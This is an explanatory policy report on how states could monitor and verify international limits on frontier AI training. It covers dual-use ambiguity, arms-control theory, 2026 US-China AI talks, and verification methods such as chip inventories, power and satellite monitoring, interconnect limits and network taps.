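# Dual-use ambiguity and plausible deniability in monitoring state AI development

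## What a monitor of an AI agreement needs to know

A technology is dual use if it has both permitted and prohibited applications. Usually the permitted applications are civilian and the prohibited ones military, though some AI proposals would forbid certain models regardless of who builds them. In arms control, dual-use ambiguity is the difficulty of telling permitted activity from prohibited activity when both rely on the same equipment. This would complicate any agreement between states to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), because the chips, buildings and engineers that could produce a prohibited model also do ordinary commercial work.

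Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a state is doing, with or without its consent. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping its agreement. A violator is a party that secretly breaks the agreement, and a compliant state is one that keeps it.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Training is the process that sets the parameters. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large body of text, images or practice problems. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

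Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A data center is a building that holds thousands of these chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. A frontier training run uses many chips on one job for weeks or months. Inference consists of many small, unrelated jobs, which together can occupy just as many chips. An owner can switch a chip from inference to training without altering the hardware, and a monitor can only partly distinguish the two by technical signs such as power draw and network traffic.

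Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A rough estimate needs four figures: the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice, and the duration in seconds. Take 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H200, and run them at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

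10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Most proposals limit the number of operations used to train a model, because developers can calculate it before training, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. They also need expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers and a large power supply, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. This proxy for capability is imperfect, since better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations.

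### Declaration rules, caps and pauses

A declaration rule requires the parties to report certain activities but doesn't forbid them. No international example exists for AI training, but the United States briefly had a domestic one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and about large computing clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A party breaks this kind of rule by filing a false report or failing to file one, so a monitor needs to know whether the reports are accurate and doesn't have to decide whether the training was acceptable.

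A cap forbids training runs above a set size. The most developed draft of an agreement with a cap comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training in FLOP, check where AI chips are and how their owners use them, and restrict dangerous research. Their draft preserves access to current AI applications that they consider safe, which creates the dual-use problem. A monitor could treat any working AI data center as a violation if all of them had to close, but under a cap they stay open, so activity alone doesn't show a violation.

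A pause stops a class of training for a time. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and to let outsiders verify that they had stopped. The major developers did not stop. If they had agreed, someone would still have had to decide which training runs counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", so in practice a pause is much like a temporary cap.

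Interest in such limits has since spread to AI companies. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (amodo, 2026), leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The public seems to lean the same way. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But a state that slows down alone risks losing ground to rivals that don't, so each wants evidence about the others both before it commits and afterwards.

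### Declared and undeclared facilities

Every verifier has to determine whether a state uses its declared facilities, the ones it reported under the agreement, as it said it would, and whether it also has undeclared facilities. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency call these the correctness and completeness of a state's declaration.

Dual-use ambiguity is worst at declared data centers. The monitor knows where the site is and may have a right to enter it, but is still uncertain what work the chips are doing. A violator who cheats there doesn't need to hide the building and can easily explain why it exists.

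A monitor needs different evidence to look for undeclared facilities. It can draw on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, used without entering the other state's territory. It can also track chip sales and electricity contracts, or interview defectors. Finding a large unreported data center is strong evidence of a violation, because the failure to declare it is a breach whatever its chips are doing. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of compliance, since no search can prove that none exists. The monitor can report only that it searched the likely places thoroughly.

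A state can also use computing power located outside its territory. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including at overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A complete map of the data centers inside a country would miss the computing power its companies rent abroad. Export records would miss chips that a state makes and installs at home, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as trying to build its own chip industry.

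### Detection and false alarms

A monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, whatever evidence it collects. Two numbers describe how good the rule is: the detection probability, which is the chance that a violation triggers an alarm, and the false-alarm probability, which is the chance that compliant activity triggers one. The figures below are invented and apply to one data center over one year.

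| What is happening at the site | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Detection: 90% | Missed violation: 10% |
| Compliance | False alarm: 1% | Correct silence: 99% |

Only the rows add up to 100 percent, and people often misread the columns. The 90 percent is the chance of an alarm if the state is cheating, not the chance that the state is cheating if there has been an alarm. The latter also depends on how likely cheating was to begin with.

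With a given body of evidence, a monitor that catches more violations will usually also make more false accusations. Suppose it treats three weeks of unusually heavy use as suspicious. If it shortens that threshold to one week, it will catch more violations but also accuse more customers who were just busy. Only better evidence, such as a new sensor or a right to enter the building, can reduce missed violations and false accusations at the same time. Dual use makes the trade-off steep because permitted and prohibited work produce much of the same evidence.

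### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limiting AI training is in force. The United States and China have been talking about AI all year, but their talks have covered warnings, testing and human control of weapons rather than limits on training.

In November 2024, under the previous US administration, the United States and China reached an understanding on AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the Sandia National Laboratories website, proposed using it as a base for a wider dialogue on military AI. Trump and Xi Jinping took up the subject at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The talks that followed in September were expected to be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington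 Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

At those talks, in Manhattan on September 20, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and the American side kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Xi visited the White House later that week, and the two governments agreed to the channel and to a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but it did announce that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's text, which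 appears alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The two governments still publish different names for the subject of their dialogue, so they are far from being able to define a training run.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) described the arrangement as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development". A week later, neither government had made public who would staff the channel or what would trigger an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even with those details filled in, the channel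 would carry only what each side chose to report, and neither has announced any right to check the other's account.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. As AsiaOne reported it, his wording covered "any military decisions" in one clause and only "major military actions" in the next, which are very different promises. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), says Xi asked that AI always remain under human control and does not mention a military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

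A limit on training doesn't look close. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose global rules that might constrain AI. Stan quoted Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who had warned after the September summit against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

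Researchers are further along than the governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation over AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start from past cooperation between the two countries and ask how to turn a broad goal for AI governance into a concrete claim that someone can check. The claim "State B ran no training job above 10^26 operations this year" is at least true or false, whereas "State B develops AI responsibly" is too vague to check.

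Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways of checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, the evidence would come from people with a right to inspect, from technical proof that a computation was what its owner says it was, and from the chips and data centers themselves. They also want the two countries to develop verification tools through research that both can trust, because each is unlikely to accept a tool that only the other understands. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and Shih and colleagues want more research and testing, with regulators and companies involved, before anyone settles on an arrangement. The paper sets out options for negotiators, and no government has adopted any of them.

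### The case of state B

There is no real agreement to study, so this section uses a hypothetical one. State B has promised its rival, state A, not to conduct any training run above 10^26 operations. State B operates 200 large data centers for commercial customers and has declared them all. The agreement permits unlimited inference and training below the cap.

If each center holds 10,000 of the chips in the earlier calculation, one center working on a single job would pass the limit in about 290 days, and ten working together would pass it in 29. A violation could therefore use 0.5% of B's declared capacity for most of a year while the other 199 centers kept serving customers.

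Suppose state A uses the alarm rule from the table. If B is compliant, A can expect two false alarms a year across the 200 sites, with an 87 percent chance of at least one if the sites are independent. If B is cheating at a single site, A can expect about 2.9 alarms, 0.9 from that site and about two from the others. So in a typical year A has to work out whether one of two or three busy data centers is training a prohibited model, and B can name a commercial customer for each.

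## Why some dual-use technologies can be controlled and others cannot

State A could settle its doubts about B's busy data centers by sending inspectors inside. B might refuse even if it is keeping the agreement, because inspectors who can see what the chips are doing can also see much else. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) built a general theory of arms control on this problem in *Dual Use Deception*. They point out that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and that every modern arms control agreement limits something with some civilian value. Dual use alone therefore can't explain why states have managed to limit warships and nuclear technology but not modern drones.

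### Detection and disclosure

The theory starts from a trade-off that Vaynman earlier modeled with Andrew Coe. States sign an agreement only if they can detect the violations that matter, and they reject monitoring that exposes too many of their other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe add that the technology affects both sides of this trade-off.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the permitted use of a technology from the prohibited one. When it is low, a violator can cheat openly at a facility with an innocent purpose, so other states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. Distinguishability therefore affects how much monitoring an agreement needs, but it does not affect how much harm the monitoring does.

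How much an inspection harms the inspected state depends on integration, which is how widely its armed forces and economy use the technology. An inspector who checks one class of military drone may learn the weak points of other drones built the same way. Widely used technologies also tend to be located near other equipment, which the inspector sees too. Even a visit to a civilian factory can show a rival how many weapons the state could produce in a war, or give the rival's companies trade secrets.

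A state can tolerate frequent inspections of an isolated technology, and it can often do without inspections if the prohibited version is easy to recognize. When a technology is widespread and its prohibited version is hard to recognize, an agreement needs the inspections that states are least willing to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Low integration | High integration |
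|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Best prospects: states need little extra monitoring, and it reveals little | Modest prospects: inspections would reveal a lot, but states can rely on their own intelligence or restrict access |
| **Low distinguishability** | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections, but can tolerate them | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them |

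These predictions apply when other things are equal. Vaynman and Volpe don't deny that the balance of power or domestic politics can cause an agreement to fail even when the technology would be easy to monitor.

To place a technology in the table, they grade four attributes of distinguishability and two of integration.

| Dimension | Attribute | What the grader asks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Physical properties | Do the civilian and military versions look different? | Battleships carry heavy guns and armor that cargo ships lack |
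| Distinguishability | Development pathway | Do they need different equipment and production methods? | The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs |
| Distinguishability | Doctrine and deployment | Do armed forces keep and operate theirs differently? | Missiles sit in remote silos, space rockets on open launch pads |
| Distinguishability | Conversion speed | How long does it take to turn one into the other? | A large civilian stock of plutonium shortens the path to a bomb |
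| Integration | Pervasiveness | How many different tasks does the technology perform? | Early satellites did a few jobs, later ones served whole industries |
| Integration | Marginal cost | How cheap is one more unit? | Commercial competition made small drones cheap, so they spread |

The grades are only "high" or "low". When the attributes point in different directions, Vaynman and Volpe weigh them by judgment.

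### What happened to 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on all 24 technologies that, by their count, states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Five changed so much that they appear twice, making 29 episodes. To avoid choosing cases by whether they fit the theory, they checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations.

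Only two episodes, long-range rockets since 1970 and space technology before 1970, combine high distinguishability with low integration, and the superpowers reached agreements on both. Five episodes fall in the "dead zone", where distinguishability is low and integration is high: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement covering any of these five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of verification.

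Six episodes involve technologies with narrow uses whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. States reached agreements in three of them, covering nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to observe than possession. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed its members to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, if they let inspectors verify that its use was peaceful. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use those inspections to steal nuclear know-how from Western industry. But they cited no military risk beyond the civilian nuclear program, and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The other three episodes, on early rockets, early firearms and hypersonic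 vehicles, produced no agreement.

The remaining 16 episodes concern technologies that are widespread but easy to distinguish, mostly conventional weapons. States limited many of them while avoiding or restricting inspections. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognize a warship under construction. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, inspectors counted aircraft and armored vehicles, but the treaty limited where they could go and for how long.

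The pattern fits the theory, but the test is weaker than these counts suggest. Vaynman and Volpe expect no agreements in the dead zone, yet they count the Biological Weapons Convention, which falls there, as support for their prediction because nobody can verify it properly. Their prediction of "modest prospects" is also hard to refute, since it is compatible with both success and failure. Some of their classifications are debatable too. They say that specialized military units handle both chemical and biological weapons, and that the related civilian industries are widespread. Yet they class chemical technology as niche, because of its narrow military role, and modern biotechnology as highly integrated. The most persuasive evidence comes from archival records in which negotiators gave their reasons.

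### Missiles and space rockets

A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. In the 1950s and 1960s, countries often used the same rockets for both. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a modified R-7 missile, and the United States launched early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles. By December 1962, US intelligence had identified the main facilities of the Soviet space program, but found that it shared boosters and launch sites with the missile program.

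In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses. Vaynman and Volpe reconstruct the terms in their online appendix. Each side could keep building as many space boosters as it liked, but it would have to declare every plant that made missiles or boosters, announce its booster production plans and all its launches, and let the other side examine each vehicle before launch. It would also have to explain how it planned to use each booster, so that it couldn't stockpile them for conversion into missiles.

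The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and the talks failed. It was also behind in missiles and expected to catch up, which gave it another reason to refuse. American officials privately had doubts about their own proposal because inspections to verify a ban on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal sensitive features of US warheads. They concluded that inspecting plants that made these vehicles would not be in the American interest.

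By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Both countries had moved their missiles from open launch pads into hardened silos to help them survive an attack, and mobile launchers followed. Missiles increasingly used solid fuel and could launch at short notice. Space rockets grew larger, mostly still used liquid fuel and spent days in preparation at well-known sites. US analysts could now tell the Soviet missile and space programs apart, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections. The SALT I and SALT II agreements of the 1970s limited intercontinental missiles, and each side used its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

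By then, the Soviet Union had also caught up, and satellite surveillance had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites had already found the Soviet facilities by 1962 but hadn't shown what the rockets were for. In a 1971 estimate, US analysts attributed their new confidence to differences between the rockets, not to better cameras. This is good evidence that monitoring had become easier, but it doesn't show that Moscow would have accepted a freeze in 1964 if the rockets had looked different.

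The separation between space rockets and missiles may not last, either. China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and Iran tested a solid-fueled space rocket in 2022. How easily civilian and military versions of a technology can be told apart depends on how states choose to build and deploy it, and those choices can change.

### The anti-satellite talks

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provisions for verification. US officials believed that their intelligence could distinguish orbiting bombs from peaceful satellites, and the evidence at the time largely supported this belief. Satellites were few and did narrow jobs, and their orbits or radio signals often revealed their purpose.

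During the 1970s, satellites took on more tasks, and some began to serve both civilian and military users. Crewed spacecraft and space stations could increasingly maneuver close to other objects and dock with them. This created ambiguity, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons with the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to include the forthcoming Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that. The Americans also suspected the Soviets of hiding weapons on satellites. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations in December 1979. Hostility alone doesn't explain the failure, because the two governments had signed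 SALT II in June of that year.

The Reagan administration rejected new Soviet proposals in the early 1980s, and the reasoning in its 1984 report to Congress closely matches Vaynman and Volpe's theory. The administration argued that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because many spacecraft built for other purposes could attack a satellite. Soviet access to suspect American systems might help, but it could "create an unacceptable risk" of exposing protected information and might also harm civilian uses of space. A third round of talks, from 1987 to 1989, failed over the same problem, even though the two sides had just agreed to intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles.

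The Reagan administration also had a motive to call a ban unverifiable, because it wanted such weapons itself. It was promoting a missile defense system that would have put weapons in space, and the United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985. The comparison with missiles still supports the theory, since the superpowers limited missiles in the same years, but the talks don't show that verification was the only obstacle.

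### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose found only in the source code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings. Because AI is spreading into so many weapons and products, they expect states to fear that even a limited inspection could expose other secrets.

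Applying Vaynman and Volpe's theory to AI is an extrapolation, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They left out anything that can't be a weapon or weapon platform on its own, including components such as microprocessors, technologies that enable other weapons, and means of production. Their appendix briefly grades some of these. It rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. But Vaynman and Volpe warn against treating the absence of agreements on such technologies as evidence for their theory, because states have had little to gain from limiting them. If governments came to fear frontier training runs as they once feared missiles, the lack of past treaties on computers would be very weak evidence about whether they could agree on limits.

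Vaynman and Volpe's forecast also concerns agreements that limit military applications, with inspectors examining algorithms. The draft from Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would instead cap training compute, so its monitors would look mainly at chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. A cap would apply to any sufficiently large training run, whether by an advertising company or an army, so monitors would not need to decide whether a model was military. They would instead have to distinguish prohibited training from all other computing, which is not obviously easier.

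*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the theory to AI and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It accepts that controlling AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but makes an exception for the development of artificial superintelligence. Developing it would require the largest data centers, which should stand out from most civilian AI work, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. States could reduce the risk to their secrets by keeping these training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. The argument would weaken if developers could split a training run across many sites or if better algorithms made it much smaller.

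The claim about integration is weaker than it seems, because the chips that would train a superintelligence are part of the economy even if superintelligence itself is not. In the example of state B, a single commercial data center could exceed the cap in under ten months. The suggestion to separate military computing is more promising, and the chemical case offers it some support. Civilian chemistry is widespread, yet states agreed to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention after industry had pressed for rules to protect its trade secrets. Inspecting a data center that does no military work would raise a similar concern about trade secrets, which governments could probably accept more easily than exposing their armed forces.

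Nuclear inspections offer another partial precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares tracking advanced chips with tracking uranium and finds that accounting can help in both cases. Nuclear and AI facilities can both contain sensitive information even when their owners comply. States have found it affordable to inspect the relatively small number of nuclear sites, but the scale may differ for AI, and it is unclear whether inspections would still be affordable.

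### Between missiles and biotechnology

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the most careful attempt to place computing power in this scheme. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. In Daley's view, a cluster of thousands of AI chips falls between fixed missiles and biotechnology and fits neither category well. Missile silos are large and do not move, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

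A training cluster has some of the silo's visibility because it needs power and specialized chips. But one cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley wants monitoring that provides evidence of compliance without exposing these secrets, but calls it "conjecture" whether that can work against a hostile state.

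This seems to fit better than putting all of AI in one cell. A large undeclared data center is more like a silo, which the monitor mainly has to find, and a declared one is more like the fermentation plant.

Daley also describes a feedback loop that the two-by-two table leaves out. A state that fears espionage will release less data. Its rival then has more doubt and asks for more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis doesn't necessarily break the cycle, since software that detects more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. Computing power may also stop being a good thing to measure, because some models can gain new abilities by doing more computation during inference, without another training run.

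A government that hopes to win the AI race may reject limits even if monitors could check them well. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the race to invest in AI to the technology's potential to amplify a state's power.

### Making AI distinguishable, or limiting what states do with it

Vaynman and Volpe returned to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They still place AI in the dead zone, but now propose to move it out through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would enforce standards that make military AI recognizable, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts at better prices or to avoid exclusion from valuable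 markets.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets when missiles moved into silos. But each side moved its missiles so they would survive an attack, which also helped the other side's monitors. A violator has no similar reason to watermark a secret military system, so the cartel would still need some way to find unmarked systems. Its standards would also do little to enforce a cap on training, because a prohibited run could be civilian.

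The 2023 article suggests another option, limiting behavior rather than capability. Monitors would watch for the effects of what a state does with a technology, and wouldn't have to establish what it has built or owns. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider a total ban on military AI unworkable, but think states could prohibit some applications if the prohibition were clear and verifiable.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under a limit on behavior, states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for some weapons, but it defeats the purpose of an agreement meant to stop a dangerous model from being built at all. Behavior is also not always visible. Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This is a limit on behavior, but an air strike looks much the same from outside whether or not a person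 approved it.

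## What can and cannot tell permitted AI computing from prohibited training

Large data centers are hard to hide, which helps a monitor look for undeclared sites. Their size doesn't help much in finding out whether state B is training a prohibited model at one of its 200 declared sites, because the work inside is hard to see.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitor's job into four tasks. At declared sites, the monitor must check that the chips did the reported work, that this work obeyed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. It must also check that no undeclared clusters exist. A careful violator will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

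Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Security functions inside AI chips that log what the chips run | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices that copy data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
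| Analog sensors | Meters for power, heat and similar signals, plus reruns of sampled work | Can be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Employees who answer a monitor's questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human sources, interception and hacking | Already in use |

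They expect that a violator could get around the three technical layers until much more research and testing is done. The three human layers need less preparation, but their reliability is unclear. Satellite images are only a supplement to these layers.

### Chip purchases and inventories

Advanced AI chips are easier to count than most industrial goods because few companies can make them. According to the United Nations, one company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

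Outsiders can already estimate a country's total AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* calculates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. The details are much less certain. For Nvidia's largest customers, Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) combines Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and capital spending figures, and it assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. Such an estimate could show roughly how many chips state B has, but not which buildings they are in.

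Purchase records also identify a chip's owner, who is often not its user. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. A large order by a cloud company might therefore serve a frontier developer, a bank or thousands of small businesses. An inventory of chips puts an upper limit on how much training a state could do, but provides almost no evidence of how much it is doing.

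Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none left. They could begin immediately if governments let them in. Later, monitors could verify chips' locations from how long their signals take to reach servers around the world, but this requires chips that can resist tampering by a government. Chips that companies sold before the agreement would be the hardest to track, because monitors would have to find out where they went.

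### Power, cooling and satellite images

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so 100,000 H100s need about 130 to 150 megawatts. A site this large has electrical substations, backup generators and rows of cooling equipment, all visible in satellite photographs.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much an analyst can learn from satellite images. One of its two cases is Colossus, the Memphis data center where Elon Musk's xAI had 200,000 AI chips. Epoch AI estimated the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts from its cooling equipment, and the published figure was 300. The range is wide because an image shows how many fans there are but not how fast they turn. Epoch AI says its cooling estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction,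 according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Colossus also provides a small example of successful monitoring. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The monitoring worked because the rule concerned large objects that stand outdoors; photographs could not have shown how many operations the chips had performed.

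Images are also good for checking claims about construction. The owner of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundations still missing, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

Finding an unannounced site is harder. The same study describes ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to the task, because a data center can look like any other large industrial building. As of November 2025, Epoch AI's public map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. That figure doesn't measure what a government could find, because the project was new and concentrated on the United States, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources.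 But it does suggest that sites are "hard to hide" only if observers combine photographs with evidence from permits, purchases and human sources.

A data center's size also affects whether a monitor can find it. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and each of state B's 10,000-chip data centers would need only about 15 megawatts. One site of that size is enough for a violation, and a monitor that could find every giant data center might miss it.

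Heat-sensing satellites may help a little. A commercial operator launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across, which should be enough to see heat from individual buildings. It could show whether a supposedly idle site is running, but not whether the site is doing prohibited training or running a busy chatbot service, since both turn electricity into heat.

Power measurements inside the building contain more information. A big training job tends to keep its chips busy for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day. But scientific simulations, large batches of inference and permitted training can also run continuously. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by power use would be difficult if a state were trying to defeat it. It might become feasible if monitors got temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them correctly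 labeled examples to learn from.

Even a perfect classifier would only distinguish training from inference. A prohibited training run looks exactly like a permitted one until its total compute exceeds the cap, so the monitor has to know which jobs belong to the same run and add up their compute.

### Traffic between chips

Training and inference differ more clearly in how chips communicate. When thousands of chips train one model, each works on a different share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine these corrections, called gradients, and repeat the process many thousands of times. The gradients for a large model contain far more data than the short pieces of text that a chatbot receives and sends.

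An interconnect limit uses this difference. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast connections to one another, but the group's connection to the outside is fast enough to carry text but too slow to carry gradients. The monitor needs physical access to the cables but does not need to see the code. Experiments with AI chips in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that a bandwidth limit can separate training from inference. Amodo has also built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual trays of chips inside a server rack.

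This kind of limit restricts what a site can do, as well as helping monitors observe it. State B would still need some sites for permitted training, but it could reserve most of its data centers for inference, leaving monitors far fewer sites to examine closely. However, a limit designed for text could disrupt a permitted service that generates video. The limit also becomes less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication, including by splitting a job across sites.

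A network tap copies the traffic itself, so a monitor can compare it with what the operator claims to be running. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the monitor will choose. To keep the cost down, the monitor then checks only a random sample, using isolated computers or possibly privacy-preserving proofs if those mature.

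Prototype taps exist, but nobody has shown that they can cover a working frontier data center. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic engineering questions that remain open. For instance, fast connections inside data centers often use light, and a tap that diverts some of it may leave the signal too weak for the receiving chip. Manufacturers would also have to produce secure taps in large numbers, and the monitor would need the key to any encrypted traffic.

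### Training that looks like inference

All these methods would work better if training and inference were still as separate as they used to be. In pretraining, the traditional first stage, a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection. Developers now also depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

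Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to run to produce those attempts. Only adjusting the parameters looks like training in the older sense. A paying customer's coding assistant and a model in training can work on the same sort of problem, and the difference is what happens to the answer afterwards. Developers also train models on text written by other models. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that leading companies would shift computing power from pretraining to later training, data generation and running AI for their own research.

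This makes a cap harder to write as well as to monitor. If the cap counts the operations used to generate attempts, a monitor has to find out why a server was running a model. If the cap excludes those operations, much of the computation used in training falls outside the limit.

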